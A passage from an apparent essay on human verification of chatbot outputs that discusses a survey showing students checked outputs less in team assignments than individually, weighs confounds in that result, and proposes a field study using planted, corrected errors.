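Studying the same people in both settings removes lasting differences between them, such as age or a suspicious nature, but their tasks still differ. In *Less Deliberate in Teams*, Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 96 computing students after three individual assignments and three team assignments in the same semester. "I did not verify the outputs" made up 7.4% of responses about checking in individual work and 32.6% in teamwork.

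The share of students who said they hadn't used a chatbot at all rose from 12.9% to 33.7%. Those students had no answers to verify, so the drop in checking doesn't establish that students leave it to their teammates. One of the team assignments required only choosing a topic and finding data, with no programming. Nizamani and colleagues point out that checking stayed lower in the two later team assignments, which did involve programming, so the type of task may not fully explain the drop. The students also chose when to use a chatbot, and repeated sampling can't correct for that.

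The most informative field study would combine both approaches. Volunteers could agree to receive a few planted errors in their work and private chats over several months, with each error corrected before they act on it. The researchers would plant the errors at random times and use the same kinds of question in both settings, such as a deadline in a client's lease and one in the volunteer's own. Knowing about the errors would make volunteers more alert than usual. The comparison would still be fair if their alertness rose equally in both settings, but volunteers who expect tests at work might relax at home.
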